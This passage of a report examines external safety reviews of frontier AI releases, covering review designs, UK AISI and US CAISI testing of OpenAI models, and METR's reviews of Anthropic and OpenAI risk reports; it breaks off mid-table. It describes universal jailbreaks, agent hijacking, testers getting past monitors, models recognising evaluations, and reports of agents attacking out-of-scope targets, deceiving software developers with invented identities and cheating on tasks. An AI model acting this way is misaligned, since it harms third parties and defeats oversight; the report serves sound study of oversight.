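# External safety reviews of AI model releases: who decides, and whether developers may revise

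## What a release review is and how its designs differ

In an external safety review, a person or organization outside the company that built an AI model examines the harm the model could do or help people do. Such reviews mostly concern frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Many reviews take place shortly before release, when the developer makes the model available outside the company. The developer may release the model to selected customers or to the public, or may publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download, copy and run. In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users and widens access only after later checks.

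Reviews differ in whether the outside reviewer can stop the release. A drug regulator and a hired security tester both look for faults, for example, but only the regulator can keep the product off the market. Reviews also differ in whether the developer may fix the model after a bad result and have it reviewed again.

### From the end of training to release

Large developers mostly follow their own written safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve of these policies. Assessments usually have two stages, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the forum's member companies. Staff first measure the model's capabilities against thresholds, for example whether it could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. If the model crosses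 a threshold, the developer adds safeguards that block or detect misuse, such as refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and account monitoring. Staff then test the safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

After that, the developer normally decides whether to release the model. Under Amazon's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), senior leadership reviews the safeguard results as part of a "go/no-go decision". Eight of the twelve policies METR reviewed included conditions for halting a deployment, but these are promises that each company makes and interprets itself. More recent policies are more complete, though Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that some lacked independent audits and clear decision authority.

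An outsider can enter at any of these points. Developers have often invited outsiders late, to test the final checkpoint, the saved version of the model that the developer intends to ship. A policy researcher told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the Astra model and received four. A voluntary standard among evaluators puts the time often needed at 20 or more.

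A review that begins late can also miss risks from internal use, since developers use models internally well before they release them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise during this period. Its example is the summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company; a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo instead wants embedded evaluators, external reviewers with continuing access inside a developer. It has an interest in this proposal, since OpenAI chose it in November 2026 as one of four organisations for such a role. Its point about timing still holds, because a release gate (a point that a model may not pass until a named person or body agrees) controls outside access but not internal use.

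### What a reviewer can examine

A review may cover the model's capabilities, its safeguards, or the developer's written case that the risk is acceptable. Each requires different materials and skills.

To measure capabilities, testers try to draw out the most the model can do. Safeguards interfere with this because a model may refuse a task it is able to perform. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that testers may need a version with limited safety training. They may also need good tools and a large computing budget, since a skilled user would have both.

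In safeguard testing, by contrast, the protections should be in place and as close as possible to what users will meet. Testers then look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, found one for cyber misuse in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The testers built software that carried the same bypass from one turn of the conversation to the next and applied it to all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

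Neither kind of result is enough to show whether a model is fit for release. Strong safeguards may make a dangerous capability tolerable, and a weak safeguard matters little if the model can't do serious harm. The developer combines both kinds of result in a risk report, a written argument, supported by evidence, that the model's risks are acceptable. A reviewer then checks the report's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum lists the usual faults: treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, selecting favourable results, reasoning in a circle, and assuming that attackers will miss simple tricks. However, a reviewer who only reads documents sees how the safeguards were designed, and may never learn that they work differently in operation.

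### Testing, advising and deciding

Testing produces a measurement, such as the share of prohibited requests that succeed with a jailbreak. Advice adds a judgement about what the developer should do, such as delaying the release or strengthening a classifier. Approval power is the authority to permit or stop the release. An outsider can test without advising, and can advise without having the power to decide. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean a systematic check of a company's claims and practices against evidence and standards. Whether an unfavourable audit blocks a release depends on who has agreed, or is legally required, to act on it.

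The developer's submission may be a model version, its safeguards, test results, a risk report, or several of these. In an approve-or-reject review, the reviewer approves or rejects the submission as it stands. The developer has no right to amend it during that review, though it may be free to start a new one. In a review with revision, the developer may change the submission in response to the findings and have it assessed again. In an advisory review, the reviewer has no approval power, so the developer may follow or ignore the findings. The reviewer may still retest a repaired model, but cannot make the repair a condition of release.

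American research ethics boards review studies on human subjects before the studies begin. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB review of research* (2020) lets a single board approve a study, require modifications before approving it, or disapprove it. If the board disapproves a study, it must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond. Investigators may not change an approved study until the board approves the change, except to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. Studies that need review by the full board generally return to it at least once a year.

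The rule also lets one experienced reviewer approve some minimal-risk studies or require changes to them, but only the full board may disapprove them. The Food and Drug Administration's parallel rule, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, has the same three verdicts.

The analogy with AI is limited. A research board weighs the risks of the study itself, and the rule excludes the possible long-range effects of applying the study's findings. A release review deals largely with later effects, because the danger comes from what other people do with the model or what the model does when they use it. Some writers still want a regulator with comparable authority. *Certified Safe* (2024), for example, urges serious consideration of approval regulation for frontier AI.

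Other designs follow security work such as penetration testing, in which a company lets specialists attack its systems. Brundage and colleagues describe testers and companies fixing faults in rounds instead of treating the test as a single pass or fail. Advisory review can also lead to repairs. They cite safety issues that British and American government testers found and developers addressed before release.

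How often developers act on outside findings is hard to establish. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 179 outside findings of significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. A fault that a company fixed without saying so would count among the 154, so the figure may understate how often companies respond. The sample also includes findings from academic studies and other reports, not only from reviews before release.

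### False approval and false rejection

A review can result in a false approval, which lets an unsafe model through, or a false rejection, which stops a safe one. With a given test, a stricter pass mark reduces false approvals but increases false rejections. A more accurate test can reduce both.

Both terms assume an agreed line between safe and unsafe, but METR noted in 2025 that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a field without stable scientific consensus. Two competent reviewers could accept the same test result and still disagree about whether the model should be released.

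AI also makes measurement harder. OpenAI's playbook describes ways a test can mislead in either direction. The last column of the table below gives the likely error of a reviewer who takes the result at face value.

| What goes wrong in the test | How the result misleads | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The model has too small a budget or poor tools | Capability looks too low | False approval |
| The model refuses tasks or deliberately underperforms | Capability looks too low | False approval |
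| The tasks are unsolvable or the scoring is unfair | Capability looks too low | False approval |
| The model exploits a shortcut or has already met the answers | Capability looks too high | False rejection |
| Testers are weaker than real attackers | Safeguards look too strong | False approval |
| Testers have far more resources than real attackers | Safeguards look too weak | False rejection |

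Tests can greatly understate or overstate what a model can do. When UK AISI raised the budget in a test of cyberattack skills from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. In METR's work on GPT-5.4, a first count suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Some of the successes came from shortcuts, and without them the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

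A model may also behave differently because the situation looks like a test. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to expect that high scores might block its deployment, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised an alignment evaluation. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave when it sees no sign of a test.

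Ordinary use is also far more varied than any test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results are hard to generalise beyond the settings tested. A model may also refuse a harmful request at first, then answer it after a user has reworded it several times. Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may miss such real-world behaviour, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

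The system under review also keeps changing, as developers adjust the model and the software around it and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments were done only once, and companies frequently updated systems without giving third parties access to reassess them. They warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that each finding state the conditions under which it remains valid.

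Both approvals and rejections can become outdated in this way. If the fault lies in a classifier, the developer may be able to replace it without retraining the model, and the rejection then applies to a version that nobody plans to release. A false approval is much harder to undo when the developer releases the model's weights, because it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, whereas it can withdraw or patch a model that runs on its own servers.

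### One finding under three designs

In a hypothetical example, a developer adds a classifier to its model, Kestrel, to block help with breaking into computer networks. An external reviewer tries 100 prohibited requests using one universal jailbreak. Kestrel gives usable answers to 80 of them, well above the agreed limit of 5.

Under approve-or-reject review, Kestrel fails. Its developer may know how to fix the classifier that same evening, but the fixed version needs a full new review. Rejection protects the public from this version of Kestrel, but the resulting delay may be much longer than the repair.

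When the developer may revise and the reviewer has approval power, the reviewer describes the jailbreak and withholds approval until the developer has dealt with it. The developer retrains the classifier, and the old jailbreak now works on 2 requests in 100. That result alone is poor evidence that the classifier is fixed, since the developer may have taught it to recognise one attack without correcting the general weakness. So the reviewer spends another week looking for new jailbreaks, finds none that exceeds the limit, and approves the repaired version.

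Under advisory review, the developer receives the same report and decides what to do. It may make the same repair and ask for a retest, restrict Kestrel to a few trusted customers, or release it unchanged on the planned date.

Now suppose the finding was wrong, and network specialists judge the 80 answers too vague to help an attacker. Approve-or-reject review has produced a false rejection, which stands unless the rules allow an appeal. Review with revision lets the developer bring in the specialists before the final verdict. Under advisory review, the developer can rightly overrule the reviewer, but it could also have overruled a correct finding.

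### Questions to put to a review

The word "review" covers so many arrangements that it says little until five questions have answers.

1. Who reviews? It may be a government body, a private firm or a nonprofit, and its independence matters as much as its skill. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that developers neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on the findings.
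2. What does the developer submit? A reviewer with only a risk report cannot check how the model behaves, and one with only the model cannot check how the company watches over it.
3. Who has approval power? The developer's management may keep it even where a government does the testing.
4. May the developer revise the submission, and does anyone retest it? Without a retest, outsiders have only the developer's word that the repair works.
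5. What do the parties publish? Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) distinguishes evaluators who may publish independently, after company review and possible redaction, from cases in which the company supplies its own summary of their key findings.

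## Voluntary testing by the British and American government institutes

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests frontier models before release. UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Both work under voluntary agreements with developers. They test a model, tell the developer what they found, and sometimes test again after the developer has fixed a problem. Their reviews are advisory because the developer decides whether to release the model.

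### From the 2023 summit to the 2026 agreements

In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, several leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute around that time, and in 2025 both dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment. That April the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share model access, research and staff. The American institute's first agreements with developers, announced in August 2024, were with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. By the end of the year the two institutes had published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

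On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. On the same day, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft to test high-risk capabilities and safeguards. UK AISI had extended its work with Google DeepMind in December 2025 through a research memorandum.

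The American agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and other research. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the agreements, so the developer decides whether to make repairs, just as it decides whether to release the model. The announcement gives no count of the evaluations that led to repairs. CAISI also took part in the separate federal review that cleared GPT-5.6.

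### How a test proceeds

Once an agreement is in place, the developer gives the institute access to a version of the model. NIST says developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's document describing the model's safety tests, says both institutes received a checkpoint representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer requests about cyberattacks. CAISI's specialists worked mainly with the first and used the second when the first refused.

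*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by UK AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes how models with their cyber safeguards disabled attacked a simulated company network. The team warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards on, as they are in public use.

CAISI can bring in evaluators from across the American government, and its agreements allow testing in classified environments. Few private testers could offer either.

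A model may change after the institute tests it. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before deployment and later received a newer checkpoint. The newer checkpoint did better on cyber tasks, so the earlier results understated its cyber abilities. It was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into from start to finish.

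After testing, the institute reports privately to the developer. For example, UK AISI and Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the Future of Life Institute, external testers sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, and Anthropic tried to reproduce these and compared them with its own investigations of the early and final versions. If the developer then fixes a problem, the institute can check the fix only if the developer supplies a working copy of the revised version in time.

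Publishing the results is usually the last step, and the developer has much control over it. The Future of Life Institute reports that evaluators tested GPT-5 before release under non-disclosure agreements, so they needed OpenAI's approval to publish their results. OpenAI also had the final say on what went into its system card. An institute's own report may not appear until the model is already in use.

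### ChatGPT Agent: flaws in a released product

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) does not give the length of either stage.

CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, partly by using the agent itself. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. The combined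 attack worked about half the time.

OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of learning of them. Its account does not say whether CAISI repeated the attack on the repaired product, so the public has only the company's claim that the repair worked.

The fast repair often makes this case useful to defenders of voluntary testing, but it is weak evidence about review before release. Customers were already using ChatGPT Agent when CAISI found the flaws. A review before release might have missed them too, since CAISI's own specialists at first judged them harmless. The case is better evidence for continuing to test after release. VentureBeat reported that other outside testers had found faults in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed before launch.

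### GPT-5: three months of attack and repair

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The safeguards were meant for both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came out in August. The institute had about three months before GPT-5's release, largely because OpenAI had not tied the testing to a single launch.

The testers had unusually deep access. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, "helpful-only" versions of the model with certain guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. They could also read the written reasoning of the monitors, which are separate AI models that check conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI switched off selected protections so that the testers could attack one part of the system at a time.

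UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's software or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to train the classifiers further.

UK AISI found jailbreaks both by hand and with automated attacks, and some of them got past the monitors. OpenAI then used the collected jailbreaks to measure and improve the monitors. The testers also found configuration faults that let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. A test of the classifier alone would have missed these faults, because they kept the content from reaching the classifier.

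OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, testers could still find universal attacks on the full system, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably catch a malicious user who tried the same thing, and that the user would eventually lose the account.

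That conclusion depends on OpenAI acting on the flags in time. During the tests, OpenAI disabled its account-banning system so that the testers could keep working. They could count the flags an attack set off but could not learn whether a real attacker would have lost access before succeeding.

UK AISI repeatedly retested repairs in this case, and the work continued through GPT-5's release. OpenAI does not report a final test by the institute on the exact configuration released to the public. The Future of Life Institute records that outside assessors of GPT-5 received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates, but does not specify which assessors received which. It also notes that OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company before the external tests ended.

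### GPT-5.5: a repair that UK AISI could not check

By April 2026 the institutes were testing models with much stronger cyber skills. One of UK AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 had never completed it. UK AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, once it had access to them. The simulation lacked the defensive tools that many real networks have, but the result still made the model's safeguards more important.

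Those safeguards failed UK AISI's test. The institute's experts took six hours to develop the universal jailbreak described earlier. OpenAI does not say how long the institute had access for this test.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. It gave UK AISI a version to check, but a configuration problem in that version prevented the institute from verifying the final safeguards. OpenAI published the system card on 23 April without this verification.

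The repair may still have worked. OpenAI says the final launch configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that it had verified from the campaigns of other outside testers it had hired or invited. This is useful evidence, but it concerns attacks that OpenAI already knew about, and the company does not say whether UK AISI's jailbreak was among them. UK AISI had announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks two months earlier, so a determined attacker would not have had to rely on the one OpenAI had tried to fix.

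OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence on the safeguards and found that they reduced the risk sufficiently. If the release had required UK AISI's approval, the institute could have asked for a correctly configured version and delayed the release until it had finished testing.

The extra delay might have been short. If experts needed six hours to break the first version, they could have spent at least that long on the repaired one within a day or two of receiving it. Stronger safeguards would require a longer search, and failing to find a jailbreak in a few days would not prove that none existed. But OpenAI could still have learned a good deal from a short test.

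### GPT-6 Astra: did an unfavourable finding change the release?

UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra examined what the model might do when nobody had asked it to cause harm. In several incidents in 2026, including one at UK AISI, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked real targets outside the test. For Astra, the institute therefore used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole setting, so the model's actions could not reach real systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers also switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them.

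In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

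UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local parts of the environment. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The 29.2% figure does not measure how often Astra would do this in normal use. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks, and the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Still, after reading the transcripts and considering the earlier incidents, UK AISI thought it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

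OpenAI knew of these results before the release. The system card it issued with the model describes independent tests involving simulated supply-chain attacks and fake identities, as the software security company Socket noted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. UK AISI published its own findings on 28 September, 25 days after the card.

The release did come with stronger protections, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour (actions that depart from what people intend) whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. This monitoring could help stop the kind of attack UK AISI saw. However, the safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives other reasons for the protections. Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own framework, and the company had learned from using the model internally,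 where it had tightened controls after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's own tests also supported stronger protections. In one, the company says, Astra found and used two previously unknown security flaws. UK AISI's findings may have strengthened the case for these measures, but the overview does not credit them with changing the model, its safeguards or the release date.

OpenAI also judged Astra's behaviour more favourably than UK AISI's results suggest. Its overview describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In the launch announcement, which Socket quotes, OpenAI said Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. UK AISI, however, had found Astra more likely than Sol to attack targets outside its scope. Both results could be correct, since the tests used different tasks and settings. But a customer would want to know why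 they disagreed, and Socket points out that the announcement omitted the independent findings.

### How long outsiders have before release

Few developers publish how long outsiders had to test a model. Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, for which miclchen compiled them from public documents with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. The table includes some private testers for comparison.

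| Model and release | Tester | Known time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | UK AISI | About three months, on biological safeguards | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release; three weeks of testing | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access seven days before release; less than a week of testing | miclchen |
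| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of attacks on the model | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Longest access: more than three and up to five weeks | Future of Life Institute |
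| Grok-4 | Not named | Longest access: more than five weeks | Future of Life Institute |

These cases may not be typical, since many developers disclose no duration. The Google and xAI figures come from the companies and give only the longest access any tester had. An access period also differs from working time, because a tester may need days to set up and a new checkpoint may arrive halfway through.

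In the disclosed cases, the two government institutes had about a week or less to test Anthropic's models. That can be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones, and even less for the developer to fix a problem and have the fix checked. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

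UK AISI had far more time to test GPT-5's safeguards because it started on prototypes, months before there was a final model. Other developers could also let testers start on prototype safeguards, which often carry over from one model to the next. Early testing works less well for a new model's capabilities and behaviour, which testers can't fully measure until the model exists.

### Do developers want the findings enough to wait?

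Advisory review can work without approval power if developers value what the testers find. They have good reason to, because an undiscovered flaw can harm customers and embarrass the company, and government specialists may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that the company's staff do not. OpenAI says that UK AISI and CAISI helped it find problems it might have missed. It also did custom engineering work to give UK AISI deeper access, which suggests that it wanted more than a government's name in its system card.

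A company can want external testers' findings and still release the model before anyone has checked its fixes. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards in response to a jailbreak, but it did not hold the release until UK AISI could test the changes.

The work and delay involved in each fix probably explain much of the difference. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent in a day, and it could improve GPT-5's safeguards while the rest of the company prepared the launch. Neither fix required it to delay a release. Astra's willingness to attack targets outside its scope was a harder problem because it came from the model's own behaviour. Changing that might have required more training and a new round of tests. OpenAI could instead rely on monitoring and other safeguards without outside approval, and that may have been a reasonable choice.

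The evidence is also skewed in the companies' favour, because the accounts of all three repairs come from OpenAI, which had reason to publicise cases in which it responded well. In the Belfer Center's much wider sample, most serious outside findings had no documented public response.

A developer could meet the objection within a voluntary agreement by promising that, if an institute finds a universal jailbreak, it will not release the model until the institute has tested the repaired safeguards. The institute would then have approval power over that one question. The developer would need some protection, such as a deadline for the retest, so that a slow institute could not hold up a safe model. The two sides would also have to agree on how much help the testers may have. UK AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, and some failures they found would have been much harder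 for an ordinary attacker to discover.

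## Private reviewers invited by the developer

Developers also choose private organisations to review their work. Some of these test models, much as the government institutes do. Others mainly read the developer's risk report, ask for the evidence behind it, and publish an opinion on whether its argument is sound. METR has published three such reviews of Anthropic's reports on its Claude models, and a fourth on the method OpenAI used to assess a model whose weights it was about to release.

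The company under review picks these reviewers and supplies nearly all the information they read. In METR's reviews, the company also had a say over publication.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models, along with an internal review and one by METR. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the report practice for obligations the company might later have. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, it might hide a back door in the company's code or tamper with the data used to train its successor. The report rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. Customers were already using both models, so no release depended on the report's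 conclusion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 was below one of the company's danger thresholds. The review began on 20 August and ended in late October.

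Anthropic's case relied on three claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex work, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two.

Its main objection was that a model may not need complex reasoning to hide a bad goal. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's monitoring relies partly on reading it. If training penalises a model for writing about misbehaviour, the model may learn to stop writing about it but continue misbehaving.

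So it mattered whether Anthropic had applied such penalties. METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions the reviewers wanted to rely on. Anthropic first replied that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic had misunderstood how it trained its own model, and the error came to light because METR asked a specific question and followed up.

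To catch any misrepresentation, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the scale of training had grown between models.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. METR calls an issue significant if it adds real uncertainty to a claim but doesn't change the report's main conclusion. METR dropped some issues because Anthropic rewrote the report, and others because Anthropic answered them in conversation or in writing. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

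### Claude Opus 4.6: doubts about the evidence

The next review followed a similar course, but METR had more doubts. Anthropic sent METR a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, received a draft review on 25 February, and returned a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk was very low but not negligible. The revision led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones.

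The largest remaining dispute concerned Anthropic's alignment assessment, its search for signs that the model had harmful goals. Much of the assessment used artificial scenarios, and METR expected that the model could recognise many of them as artificial. Without a study of how often this happened and how it affected the model's behaviour, good results were weak evidence that the model had no harmful goals. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. In its own tests, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not run or checked the two models in the same way. METR was therefore "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

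Anthropic settled some objections with information it had left out of the report. For instance, it had used an AI system to scan its training environments (the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards) for any that rewarded seeking power, but the scan had failed on 4% of them. After Anthropic told METR that people had done a basic check of those, METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. In another exchange, Anthropic disclosed flaws in a test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than the report had stated. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

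These exchanges improved METR's judgement, but the public can't repeat the reasoning and has to trust METR's account of what it learned in private.

METR (2026) published reviews of both drafts and recommended that readers use the first review because it covers Anthropic's original submission. Publishing both reviews is useful wherever a developer may revise, because readers who saw only the final version could not tell a careful first submission from a weak one that the reviewer had helped to repair.

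METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release would not have this evidence.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The main concern was automated research on AI itself, because it could speed up progress in every other dangerous area.

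By then Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the tests Anthropic used for this purpose, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The company asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none believed it could.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at a count of zero. Five people had at first answered differently. According to METR's earlier review, three of them thought a replacement likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. However, it told METR that one of them had never directly answered no.

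The survey's design also caused problems. The lowest option was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. The introduction told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a danger level, and a heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which may also have pushed the results in one direction. METR had no reason to think that the pressure was strong, but it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

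METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but AI could greatly speed up progress without it. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress might be dangerously fast even while people still chose the research direction.

METR (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. A simple approve-or-reject decision could not have recorded that METR accepted the conclusion but rejected the argument for it, and a developer that quoted only METR's "agree" would mislead its readers.

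METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey, so it removed one significant and one minor issue from an updated review. The correction would make the report more accurate, but the survey would still be just as weak. For future surveys, METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and an answer option for people who put the chance below 1%. In the sabotage review, it had also urged Anthropic to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. Wider monitoring would reduce risk directly, whereas most of the changes METR recorded were to the text.

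### gpt-oss: a review before the weights went out

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was a harder case because the company planned to publish the model's weights. OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could then retrain the model to do harm. Before releasing the weights, it therefore retrained the model itself to stop it refusing requests and to improve its skills in biology and hacking. It then checked whether the retrained model reached the "High" danger level in the company's own framework.

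OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review this method before the release. They saw an early draft of the research paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on an older model, o4-mini. They then met the researchers to ask questions.

According to METR (2025), OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve how it drew out or measured dangerous capabilities, and were feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask whether it should release the weights, and METR did not assess this.

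METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The table shows how many it later considered implemented.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
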